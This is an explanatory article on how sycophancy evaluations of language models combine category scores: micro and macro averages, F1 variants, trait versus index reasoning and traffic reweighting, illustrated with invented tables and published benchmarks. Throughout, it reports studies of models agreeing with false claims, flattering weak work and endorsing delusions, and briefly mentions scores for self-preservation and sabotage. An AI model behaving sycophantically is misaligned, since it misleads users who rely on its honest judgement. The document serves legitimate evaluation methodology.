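# Averaging Scores Across Behaviour Categories in Language Model Evaluations: Equal Samples, Equal Categories and Severity Weights

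## Categories, weights and the two averages

A behavioural evaluation of a language model measures how often the model does a particular thing, such as refusing a harmless request or agreeing with a user who is wrong. The evaluator collects prompts, runs the model on them, and has a person or a second model score the responses. Most behaviours worth measuring come in several kinds. Sycophancy, for example, is the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement, and it includes both accepting a false claim about history and telling a weak writer that his novel is ready for publishers. An evaluation of sycophancy therefore tends to test several kinds, each with its own number of prompts, and then often reports a single overall score.

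A model's overall score depends on how much each behaviour category counts. The evaluator can count every prompt equally, count every category equally, or give more weight to categories where failures do more harm. Changing this choice can reverse the ranking of two models even when the prompts, responses and individual scores stay the same.

An *item* is one test prompt or conversation, together with the model's response and its score. A *category* is a group of items that test one kind of the behaviour being evaluated. In the simplest scoring, an item gets 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The *category rate* is then the share of the category's items that get a 1. The *headline score* is the single number the evaluator reports for the whole evaluation.

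*SyPS* (2026), a paper on how sensitive measured sycophancy is to the prompt, scores this way. It gives every response a 0 or a 1, but the criterion for a 1 differs between datasets. When the user makes a statement that rests on an assumption, the response gets a 1 if the model agrees. For open-ended questions, a judge based on GPT-4 decides, and for moral dilemmas, the response gets a 1 if the model affirms the user's framing. Each dataset is then a category with its own rate. If an evaluation grades responses on a scale instead, the category's mean score replaces the rate and the arithmetic below stays the same.

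### One formula, two sets of weights

Every average of category rates has the form

S = w_1 × r_1 + w_2 × r_2 + … + w_K × r_K, or for short S = Σ w_c × r_c

where K is the number of categories, r_c is the rate in category c, and w_c is the *weight* of category c, the share of the headline score that its rate supplies. The weights are never negative and they sum to 1.

The *micro average* counts every item equally. If category c has n_c items out of N in total, its weight is w_c = n_c / N. The number of sycophantic responses in the category is n_c × r_c, so adding these up over the categories and dividing by N gives the total number of sycophantic responses over the total number of items. An evaluator who pools all the responses and takes the mean is therefore weighting each category by its size, even if unintentionally. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini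 models, reports a micro average before its results for separate categories, with a mean sycophancy score of 1.60 over all 8,830 responses.

The *macro average* counts every category equally, however many items it has, so w_c = 1 / K. The evaluator computes the rate within each category, then takes the unweighted mean of those rates.

Both averages can be read as probabilities. The micro average is the chance that the model is sycophantic on an item drawn at random from all the items. The macro average is the same chance when a category is drawn at random first, and then an item from that category. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, gives this two-stage reading for macro recall, which averages a classifier's recall across classes in the same way.

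### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator runs two models, A and B, on a sycophancy evaluation with 1,000 items in four categories. The figures are invented. The rates measure sycophantic behaviour, so lower is better.

| Category | Items | Micro weight | Macro weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false factual claim | 600 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 10% | 20% |
| Praising weak work | 250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20% | 24% |
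| Siding with the user in a dispute | 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 40% | 25% |
| Endorsing a delusional belief | 50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 30% | 10% |
| **Micro average** | | | | **16.5%** | **21.0%** |
| **Macro average** | | | | **25.0%** | **19.75%** |

Model A gives 60 + 50 + 40 + 15 = 165 sycophantic responses out of 1,000, a micro average of 16.5%. Model B gives 120 + 60 + 25 + 5 = 210, or 21.0%, so A is better by 4.5 percentage points by this measure. The macro averages are (10 + 20 + 40 + 30) / 4 = 25.0% for A and (20 + 24 + 25 + 10) / 4 = 19.75% for B, which makes B better by 5.25 percentage points.

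Both calculations are correct. A does better on false claims and weak work, and B does better on disputes and delusions, but the two averages weight those leads differently. A's ten-point lead on factual claims counts for 6 points in the micro average but only 2.5 in the macro average. B's twenty-point lead on delusional beliefs counts for 1 point in the micro average and 5 in the macro average.

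The difference between the two averages looks larger for single items. Under the micro average, each item makes up 0.1% of the headline score. Under the macro average, an item about a delusional belief makes up 0.25 / 50, or 0.5%, and an item about a factual claim makes up 0.25 / 600, or about 0.04%. One response to a deluded user therefore moves the macro average twelve times as far as one response to a user who has a fact wrong, which also affects the standard error.

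### When the two averages agree

Subtracting one average from the other gives

micro − macro = Σ (n_c / N − 1 / K) × r_c

If all categories have the same number of items, every bracket is zero and the two averages are identical for every model. They are also identical for a model with the same rate in every category, because the brackets sum to zero. More generally, the averages agree for a model whenever category size and category rate are uncorrelated across the categories, which can happen by chance. In the example, A's micro average is 8.5 points below its macro average because A does worst in the small categories. B's micro average is 1.25 points above its macro average, mostly because B does best in the smallest category.

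The sizes are also equal when the evaluator scores every item for every category, as the ELEPHANT benchmark does in rating each prompt on several dimensions of social sycophancy. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model acting as judge rated each of 175 responses from 0 to 4 on seven attributes, including overt flattery, submissive language and conformity to the user's beliefs. Each attribute has the same number of ratings, so the mean of all 1,225 ratings (the micro average) equals the mean of the seven attribute means (the macro average). An evaluator could still give flattery less weight than false agreement.

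The choice between the two averages can make very little difference in a real evaluation. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories and ranked them by both averages. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.988, where 1 means an identical order. The overall order therefore barely changed, but a correlation this high still allows models with close scores to swap places.

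When two models' overall scores are close, the average also tends to hide the most about how they differ by category. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of language models with nearly equal overall accuracy on English questions. The median gap in overall score was 1.24 percentage points, but the median gap within subjects was 4.70 points, taking for each pair the mean absolute difference across subjects. When differences of that size favour one model in some subjects and the other model in the rest, changing the weights can reverse the ranking.

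### Where the terms come from

The terms "micro" and "macro" come from the evaluation of search engines and text classifiers. *Evaluating Text Categorization* (Lewis, 1991) carried them over from search to classification. A search system with q queries and d documents makes q × d decisions about whether to retrieve a document. Microaveraging computes a measure over all these decisions as one group, while macroaveraging computes it for each query and then takes the mean. Search researchers had favoured macroaveraging, partly because it gives each user's query equal weight, whereas microaveraging gives more weight to users who wanted many documents. In classification, categories take the place of queries, and researchers mostly used microaveraging.

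Lewis thought the choice between the two averages depended on how the categories would be used. He considered the micro average very appropriate for a library whose users search for each category about as often as it occurs in the documents. He considered the macro average more informative for a company that uses the categories to route documents to divisions it regards as equally important. He added that the choice would often not be clear-cut, and that his framework only counts right and wrong decisions, so it ignores that some errors may be worse than others.

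In classification, the gap between the two averages can be large. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification*, a chapter section from a 2008 textbook, gives a two-class example using precision, the share of documents assigned to a class that belong there. The classifier assigns 20 documents to the first class, 10 of them correctly, and 100 to the second, 90 of them correctly. The macro average is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70, and the micro average is 100 / 120, or about 0.83.

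The micro weights in this example, 20/120 and 100/120, depend on how many documents the classifier assigned to each class. A second classifier that assigned 60 documents to each class would get equal weights on the same test set. For category rates such as sycophancy rates, the test set fixes the weights, so they are the same for every model. The test set also fixes the weights for recall, the share of a class's documents that the classifier finds, because recall's denominator is the number of documents that truly belong to the class.

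### Why F1 is a different matter

Much of the advice about micro and macro averages concerns F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Sycophancy evaluations use F1 mainly to test the judge, by comparing its labels with human ones, rather than to test the model. Results about averaging F1 do not carry over to averaging rates.

The reason is that F1 is not linear in the counts. For a single class, Opitz writes it as twice the number of correct assignments, divided by the sum of the number of items the classifier assigned to the class and the number that belong there. The denominator depends on how many items the classifier assigns to the class, so it can differ between batches of equal size. A rate per item has the same denominator in each such batch, so its mean across batches always equals the pooled rate. Suppose two batches of 100 items each contain 10 true members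 of a class. In the first batch the judge flags exactly those 10, so F1 is 1. In the second it flags 40, including the 10, so F1 is 20 / 50 = 0.40. The mean is 0.70. The pooled batches have 20 correct flags, 50 flags in all and 20 true members, so the pooled F1 is 40 / 70, or about 0.57.

With F1, the choice of average can still change which system looks better. On a standard collection of Reuters news articles with 90 classes, Stanford NLP reports a micro-averaged F1 of 89% for a support vector machine and 86% for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Their macro-averaged F1 is the same, 60%. A third method, naive Bayes, falls from 80% to 47% because it does badly on small classes, some of which have only about ten positive training examples.

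"Macro F1" is also ambiguous, because two formulas share the name. The first computes F1 for each class and takes the mean. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which tests language models on sorting German survey answers, uses this formula. The second averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then combines the two means into one F1. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) uses this one. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) proved that the second figure is never lower than the first, that the two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class, and that the gap can approach 0.5.

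In Opitz and Burst's extreme case, a classifier sorts 10,200 items into two classes. It gets 100 right in each and puts the remaining 10,000, which all belong to the second class, into the first. It is right about 2% of the time. The first class has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01, and the second class has the reverse. F1 is about 0.02 for both classes, so the mean of the F1 scores is also about 0.02. But mean precision and mean recall are both about 0.505, so the other "macro F1" is about 0.505. Opitz and Burst also constructed a pair of classifiers that the two formulas rank in opposite orders. They recommend the mean of the per-class F1 scores and ask authors to at least state which formula they used.

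None of this affects the weighted sum of category rates, where each item belongs to one category and one more sycophantic response in category c raises S by exactly w_c / n_c.

### Averaging in two steps

Many recent papers use a macro average without much discussion, averaging within categories and then across them. *UniSAFE* (2026), a three-level safety benchmark for models that handle several media, computes the share of harmful outputs in each subcategory and then macro-averages across the safety categories to prevent imbalance between domains. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, score language models trained on different collections of web text by taking the mean over the tasks in each category and then the mean over categories. They say they do this to stop categories with more benchmarks from dominating.

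In the second case, the unit inside a category is a whole benchmark rather than a single question. Ledneva and colleagues similarly get one score from each of their 100 tasks, so an average over the tasks gives equal weight to tasks of very different sizes. The label "micro" or "macro" is therefore incomplete until the author says what the units are.

Steps before the averaging can also shift the weights. Alrashed and Orabona first rescale each task's accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, by subtracting the guessing rate b and dividing by 1 − b. This is sensible, since 50% accuracy is no better than guessing on a two-choice test but twice the guessing rate on a four-choice one. However, the division turns one point of raw accuracy into 2 points on a two-choice task and 1.33 on a four-choice task. Within a category, a gain in raw accuracy on the two-choice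 task therefore counts one and a half times as much as the same gain on the four-choice task, although the formula gives both tasks the same weight.

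## Whether the forms of sycophancy belong in one score

Before choosing between a micro and a macro average, an evaluator has to decide whether to average the categories at all. That depends on why they are in the same evaluation.

### Traits and indexes

The categories may be symptoms of a *trait*, a single tendency that produces all of them. A model with a strong tendency to please, for example, would agree with false claims, praise weak work and side with the user in disputes. Alternatively, the categories may make up an *index*, a total that the evaluator defines by listing its parts. A consumer price index includes both bread and rent because households pay for both, even if their prices never move together.

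If sycophancy is a trait, models with a high rate in one category should tend to have high rates in the others. Each category is then a rough measure of the same trait, and adding or dropping one mainly changes the precision of the score. If the score is instead an index, the categories don't have to correlate. They belong together because the evaluator cares about all of them, so dropping one changes what the score measures.

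Weights also matter less for a trait. Suppose model m's rate in category c is

r_mc = a_c + b_c × t_m + e_mc

where t_m is the model's level of the trait, a_c and b_c are constants for the category, and e_mc is everything else that affects this model's rate in this category. The headline score is then

S_m = Σ w_c a_c + (Σ w_c b_c) × t_m + Σ w_c e_mc

The first sum is the same for every model. The middle term ranks the models by t_m under any weights, provided every b_c is positive. The weights can therefore change the ranking only through the last sum, and they will rarely do so if the category-specific effects are small.

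Real categories fall somewhere between perfect correlation and none. Suppose the rates vary equally across models in every category, and every pair of categories has the same correlation ρ. The correlation between headline scores with weights w and headline scores with weights v is then

(ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ w_c v_c) / √[(ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ w_c²) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ v_c²)]

The table applies this to the invented evaluation from the previous section, with micro weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and macro weights of 0.25 each. The last column also assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.

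| Correlation between categories | Correlation between the two averages | Model pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 4% |

The two averages rank almost a quarter of all model pairs differently when the categories are uncorrelated, and one pair in 22 even when the correlation is 0.9.

Two categories can differ in average severity even if the models come in the same order in both. *The Granularity Gap* reports mean severities on a five-point scale from 1.72 for unethical proposals to 3.27 for demands for praise, but a gap that large is compatible with any correlation between the two categories across models.

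### Correlations across models

Syco-bench comes closest to a direct test, because it scores the same models on four kinds of sycophancy. Picking Sides measures how far a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, and Mirroring measures how far its position follows the user's. Attribution Bias measures how much it favours an idea because the user proposed it. Delusion Acceptance measures how far it plays along with delusional statements. Models' scores differ substantially within each test, but the relationships between the tests are "generally weak". The developers suggest that each test may capture a fairly independent aspect of sycophancy, or that some of the tests may not fit their concept of it.

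Measurement error may also explain the weak correlations. The expected correlation between two noisy tests is the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a test's variance that comes from real differences between models. If two forms of sycophancy correlate at 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is about 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. An evaluator can estimate reliability by splitting each test in half and correlating the halves across models. Without this check, weak correlations do not rule out a common trait. But models have to be ranked on their measured scores, so an average of the four Syco-bench tests will depend on the weights whether or not the forms share a trait.

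Correlations can be moderate even within a single category, agreement with false factual claims. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,608 factual questions to 14 open-weight models. Each model answered each question on its own, with a correct suggestion from the user, and with an incorrect one, and the suggestions came in 21 phrasings. Four of the seven metrics describe changes of answer:

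- The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that turn wrong after an incorrect suggestion.
- The regression rate is the share of initially correct answers that turn wrong after a correct suggestion.
- The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that turn right after a correct suggestion.
- The self-correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that turn right after an incorrect suggestion.

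The other three are accuracy and two stability rates, which give the shares of right and wrong answers that stay as they were.

Across the models, the sycophancy rate correlates at 0.51 with the regression rate and at −0.65 with the self-correction rate. Seo and colleagues conclude that the metrics are related but not interchangeable. That seems right, though 14 models are too few to estimate any one correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.03 to 0.82, and it should be wider because several of the models come from the same family. Some of the other correlations follow from how the metrics are defined. A stability rate and the matching rate of change always add up to 1, because if 30% of correct answers turn wrong under some condition, 70% stay correct.

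The four rates also differ in whether a high value is good or bad. Averaged over topics and models, 19.5% of right answers turned wrong after an incorrect suggestion, while 52.8% of wrong answers turned right after a correct one. An evaluator who combined both into a single "flip rate" would penalise a model for accepting good corrections. Positive weights can't fix this, so the evaluator has to reverse the desirable category's score or exclude it before averaging.

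The correlations are stronger in *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), a much broader evaluation of 24 models from nine providers. It used 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from sycophancy and privacy protection to sabotage. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The correlations between pairs of behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. In a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of behaviours that explains the most variation between models, the first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. Petrova and Burden liken this pattern to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

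They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Alpha is commonly used to measure how consistently a set of items reflects one thing, but it rises with the number of items. For K standardised items with a mean correlation of r, it equals K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r). With 37 behaviours and r = 0.54, this gives 0.978, but four behaviours with the same mean correlation would give only 0.82. With 37 behaviours, even a mean correlation of 0.2 would give 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent. The variance explained by the first component is better evidence for a common factor than alpha.

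It is less clear what the common factor is. Among the 19 models with a score on a general index of capability, the factor correlated with that score at 0.72, so the two share about half their variance. Petrova and Burden add that developers may apply similar training to all the behaviours, and that 24 models are too few for the standard checks on an analysis of 37 behaviours. Because sycophancy is only one of the 37, their result provides evidence on whether it correlates with honesty or resistance to sabotage, but almost no evidence on whether models that praise weak work also tend to endorse delusions.

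Self-preservation is the exception to the pattern. Its loading, or correlation with the component, is −0.113, while the loadings of the other 36 behaviours range from 0.232 to 0.963. With 24 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so self-preservation looks unrelated to the other behaviours rather than opposed to them. An average over all the behaviours would largely hide a failure on self-preservation. If each behaviour counted equally, a drop from 5 to 1 in a model's self-preservation score would lower its average by 4/37, or 0.11 points, which is less than the 0.13 points between the models in first and third place overall.

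### Correlations in people's ratings

Psychologists usually study traits by checking whether ratings correlate. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, did this for chatbots with 877 participants in three studies. Each participant read one conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated their agreement with statements about the chatbot. The researchers cut the statements from 30 to eight, which fall into three facets: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it), obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation). The correlations between the facets ranged from 0.27 to 0.62. Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored higher on all three than chatbots instructed to challenge the user.

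Rehani and colleagues treat the facets as parts of one underlying construct. However, their correlations describe how ratings vary from one conversation to another, so they can't be used as correlations across models. In the second study, they also instructed the sycophantic chatbots to both agree and flatter, which would raise ratings of those two facets together even if models did not normally combine them.

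Excitement was associated with favourable perceptions of the chatbots among participants, obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, and uncritical agreement with a mixture, which complicates averaging the three. Excitement may therefore be part of what people perceive as sycophancy without being a fault, or at least not the same kind of fault. Its weight also depends on how the average is taken, since it makes up 25% of the mean over statements (two of the eight measure it) but 33% of the mean over the three facets.

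### ELEPHANT and its 47%

ELEPHANT is an index. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, start from the sociological concept of "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others, and define social sycophancy as preserving the user's face to excess. From this they derive five behaviours:

- emotional validation, which is reassurance and empathy without critique
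- moral endorsement, which is telling users that they did nothing wrong when they did
- indirect language, such as hedged suggestions
- indirect action, which is advice on coping that leaves the user's situation as it is
- accepting the user's framing of the problem

Nothing in the derivation requires the five to correlate.

Eight language models and humans answered 3,027 personal questions, and a judge model labelled the answers for four of the behaviours. The gaps below are as published and can differ by a point from the difference between the rounded rates.

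| Behaviour | Models | Humans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% | 53 |
| Indirect language | 87% | 20% | 67 |
| Indirect action | 53% | 17% | 36 |
| Accepting the framing | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| **Unweighted mean** | **76.5%** | **29.75%** | **46.5** |

The abstract reports that models preserve face "47% more than humans". This figure is the unweighted mean of the four gaps in percentage points. The rounded gaps average 46.5, and the rounded rates average 76.5% for models and 29.75% for humans, a difference of 46.75. The relative increase is far larger, because the models' average rate is about 2.6 times the humans'. The 47% excludes moral endorsement, which Cheng and colleagues measured on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the crowd had not.

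Other weights would give a very different headline figure. Cheng and colleagues note that validation and indirect language concern the wording of a response, while indirect action and framing concern its substance. The mean gap is 60 points for the two wording behaviours and 33 points for the two substantive ones. Cheng and colleagues also found the wording behaviours easier to reduce. A developer who reduced only the wording behaviours to the human level would cut the headline figure from 46.5 to 16.5 points, but its models would still accept users' mistaken premises as often as before.

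The models' ranking also depends on the weights. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest mean rate over the four behaviours, 0.61. GPT-4o, the two Mistral models and the three Llama models all had means of 0.83 or 0.84. On emotional validation alone, the Mistral models had the lowest rates.

The later version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the definition in terms of face but covers 11 models instead of eight. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), the benchmark now has four dimensions: validation, indirectness, framing and moral sycophancy. It no longer includes indirect action. Moral sycophancy means taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is, so the test presents the same conflict from both perspectives. This is a cleaner test than moral endorsement, because a model that clears one poster may just have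 lenient standards, while a model that backs both parties contradicts itself. Because of these changes, headline figures from the two versions are not comparable. Dropping indirect action from the 2025 figures would by itself raise the mean gap from 46.5 to 50 points.

The dimensions can also change by different amounts during training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives ELEPHANT rates for successive checkpoints of several models. In one case, the first stage of training raised validation by 38.8 points over the base model, indirectness by 70.1 and framing by 15.9. The next stage lowered them by 44.8, 13.6 and 13.2. All three rose and then fell together, which suggests some common cause. But the amounts differed so much that validation ended 6.0 points below the base model and indirectness 56.5 points above it. The mean net change is a rise of 17.7 points, which describes none of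 the three well.

Different evaluations of sycophancy can disagree even more sharply. In SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most sycophantic model and GPT-4o the least. Cheng and colleagues point out that their own result was the reverse, and conclude that agreement with explicit factual claims does not predict social sycophancy. The comparison is based on the rankings of a few models, not a correlation across many, and there are at least two other explanations for the reversal.

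SycEval counts some good behaviour as sycophancy. According to *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), it challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts any resulting change, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When they repeated the procedure on 400 questions with a newer model, the GPT-4o grader flagged 93 replies, 46 of which had gone from wrong to right. A stronger grader flagged only 40 when given the same replies.

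The other explanation is that Gemini was harsh in general. When the models had to give a bare verdict on the Reddit posts, Gemini wrongly cleared only 18% of the posters the crowd had blamed, against 52% for GPT-4o. But it also blamed 47% of the posters the crowd had cleared, against 5% for GPT-4o. A model that blamed everyone would score well on a measure that counts only undeserved approval.

### When a category counts warmth as failure

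An index of sycophancy must include only bad behaviours, and critics of ELEPHANT doubt that validation is one. Pulipaka and colleagues object that the benchmark counts acknowledging a user's feelings as sycophancy, so it can penalise warranted warmth. They give the example of a user who believes that the earth is flat and whose peers have just humiliated him for it. A good reply tells him plainly that the earth is round and also sympathises with him, but a score that penalises sympathy favours a reply that only corrects him.

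Their own benchmark, FIGS, therefore has two separate scores. The sycophancy score measures whether the model's judgements follow the evidence, and the "calibrated validation" score measures whether the model accurately and respectfully acknowledges what the user shared. Of the 500 scenarios, each a ten-turn conversation with a simulated user, 390 target sycophancy and 110 target validation. Pulipaka and colleagues ran eight models with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told them to put accuracy first. The accuracy prompt lowered the rate of sycophancy failures for all eight models and raised the rate of validation failures for all eight, significantly for five. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% on sycophancy and rose from 5.5% to 41.8% on validation.

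Whether the accuracy prompt made Gemini better overall depends on the weights. Its sycophancy score improved by 57.0 points and its validation score worsened by 36.3, so a weighted average improves if validation's weight is below 57.0 / 93.3, or about 61%. Validation would have a weight of 22% if all scenarios were pooled and 50% if the two categories were weighted equally, so the prompt improves both averages. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9% and left validation failures at about 1%. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so the result mainly shows that the trade-off is not fixed.

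Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) independently support the objection in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They added up four indicators of social sycophancy, three of them from ELEPHANT, for replies that told a Reddit poster he was in the wrong. The total correlated at 0.64 with receptiveness, a social psychology term for language that signals willingness to engage with someone else's view. When they had a model rewrite human comments to be more receptive, 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict, but their sycophancy scores rose substantially.

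Given this result, validation, indirectness and acceptance of framing could correlate strongly because all three pick up a warm style. An evaluator looking only at the correlations might mistake that shared style for a sycophancy trait.

In a further experiment by Isley and colleagues, 200 participants compared replies with more receptive rewrites of them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher and the rewrites of models' replies 0.13 points higher. Preference alone is weak evidence that the warmth is harmless, since people may like being flattered. Cheng and colleagues found more emotional validation and indirect language in the responses that people preferred in three datasets used for training, and they suspect that such preferences cause sycophancy. Isley and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that the overall pattern held among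 participants who themselves thought the poster was in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues concede part of the criticism in the 2025 ELEPHANT paper, where they write that some users may want emotional validation and that the ideal behaviour remains unclear. They also measure the gap between model and human answers, so that only warmth beyond the human level adds to it. This helps, but the gap then depends on how warm the human writers were, and strangers on internet forums can be blunt. The objection largely does not apply to moral sycophancy in the later version, because a model can be kind to both parties in a conflict and still tell one of them that he was at fault.

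### What correlations can justify

If the categories correlate strongly across a large and varied set of models, an evaluator can use one score to rank similar models without worrying much about the weights. The correlations hold only for models like those in the set. A new system prompt or training method can break them, as the accuracy prompt did when it moved the two FIGS scores in opposite directions. Developers who train against the headline score have a reason to look for such changes.

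Even when categories correlate strongly, the level of the score also depends on the weights. Suppose model A fails on 10% of false claims and 1% of delusional beliefs, and model B fails on 20% and 2%. A does better than B under any weights. But suppose a developer releases only models with a headline score below 5%. With equal weights, A scores 5.5% and B scores 11%, so both fail. With a weight of 0.9 on delusional beliefs, they score 1.9% and 3.8%, so both pass. For this kind of decision, the weights need a justification even when the categories correlate perfectly.

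An index can combine categories that are only weakly correlated. A safety agency can add deaths from fires to deaths from floods, although the two are unrelated, because a death counts the same in both. The forms of sycophancy don't start with a common unit like this. An evaluator who combines weakly correlated categories has to state what the total is supposed to measure and derive the weights from that, because statistical analysis of the scores can't determine either one.

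## Counting every sample equally

One total that an evaluator might want to report is how often people who use a model encounter sycophancy. The argument for the micro average is that it estimates this frequency. It has three premises:

1. The headline score should tell readers how often users encounter the behaviour.
2. The items are a random sample of real use.
3. In a random sample every item represents the same amount of use, so the share of items with a sycophantic response estimates the share of use with one.

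The statistics are straightforward. Let p_c be the *traffic share* of category c, the fraction of real use that falls into it. A random sample of N items contains about N × p_c items from the category, so the micro weight n_c / N is close to p_c. The micro average is then close to

F = Σ p_c × r_c

which is the frequency of the behaviour in use. The evaluator doesn't need to know the traffic shares, because the sample reproduces them. Nor does it matter where the evaluator draws the lines between categories, since splitting one in two leaves the micro average unchanged.

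The micro average also uses the data efficiently. For fixed category sizes, the variance of a headline score is Σ w_c² × r_c(1 − r_c) / n_c. If r_c(1 − r_c) is the same in every category, the micro weights minimise this sum. In the invented evaluation, model A's micro average has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for its macro average. To make the macro average as precise, the evaluator would need about 3.6 times as many items in every category. But this precision matters little if the items don't represent use, because the micro average then estimates the wrong frequency.

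The evaluator must also choose a unit of use. If the evaluator samples turns (one user message and the reply to it), someone who sends 100 messages counts 100 times as much as someone who sends one. The result is a rate per turn, which can differ greatly from a rate per user. If 0.05% of turns contained failures and failures were independent, a user with 1,000 turns would have a 39% chance of encountering at least one. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain users' conversations, so fewer people would encounter any and some would encounter many.

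### When the items do not represent use

Many behavioural evaluations are *stress-test sets*, whose items the evaluator chose because they are hard or revealing. One example is OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks", which test for disallowed content such as harassment. The items resemble real conversations, but OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. In the system cards that describe its models' safety testing, such as the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that error rates on these items do not represent average traffic.

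The difference is very large. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4. The table shows five of its nine categories of disallowed content.

| Category | Failures on stress-test items | Failures per 100,000 turns of real use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
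| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The ratio ranges from 0 to about 1,200 across categories, so an evaluator cannot convert the stress-test results into frequencies by dividing them by a constant. Sexual content is the most common failure in real use but the third most common on the stress-test set. An average of the stress-test results therefore does not measure how often users encounter failures, however the evaluator weights it.

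Even when the individual items are realistic, the number in each category may only reflect how easy they were to write. In the invented evaluation, the 600 false factual claims might come from an existing trivia dataset, while the 50 delusional conversations might each need a clinician's help. Real evaluations differ in size even more. Pooling Seo and colleagues' factual questions with Pulipaka and colleagues' scenarios, and counting each item once, would give the factual questions about 99% of the weight.

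The number of samples in each category can also follow from an experimental design. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote yes/no questions on hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medical topics. They then wrote ten non-question versions of each question, varying how certain the user sounds, whose perspective the sentence takes and whether it affirms or denies. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of framing, but a mean over all the prompts would give non-questions ten times the weight of questions. The researchers didn't choose that ratio to match how people write to chatbots.

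### Reweighting by traffic share

An evaluator can correct for unrepresentative category sizes by weighting each category's rate by its share of traffic instead of its share of samples. Survey researchers call this post-stratification and use it when, for example, too many pensioners answer a poll. In the invented example, false factual claims might make up 70% of the relevant use, weak work 25%, disputes 4.9% and delusional beliefs 0.1%.

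| Category | Micro weight | Traffic share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false factual claim | 60% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Praising weak work | 25% | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Siding with the user in a dispute | 10% | 4.9% | 40% | 25% |
| Endorsing a delusional belief | 5% | 0.1% | 30% | 10% |
| **Micro average** | | | **16.5%** | **21.0%** |
| **Reweighted average** | | | **14.0%** | **21.2%** |

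The sum is 7 + 5 + 1.96 + 0.03 = 13.99% for A and 14 + 6 + 1.225 + 0.01 = 21.235% for B. A's lead grows from 4.5 points to 7.2 because A does better in the two categories that make up 95% of use. One response to a false claim now changes the score 58 times as much as one response to a delusional belief.

These traffic shares cover only conversations that fall into one of the four categories. Most real use, such as requests for code or translations, may give the model no opportunity for this kind of sycophancy. If the four categories made up 2% of all turns and sycophancy never occurred elsewhere, A's frequency over all use would be 0.28% rather than 14.0%. The ranking would be the same, but a reader who took 14.0% as the chance of a sycophantic reply on a given turn would overestimate it by a factor of 50.

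Reweighting requires traffic data, which usually only the developer has. It also requires sorting the traffic into categories, which is hard when a category is rare. If a classifier finds every delusional conversation but also flags 0.5% of the others by mistake, a true share of 0.1% will look like 0.6%. That would hardly change A's headline score, but it would multiply the estimated number of endorsed delusions by six.

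The shares also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category's failure rate varied more from week to week under one OpenAI model than between models. They caution that OpenAI also changed system prompts during those periods, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation.

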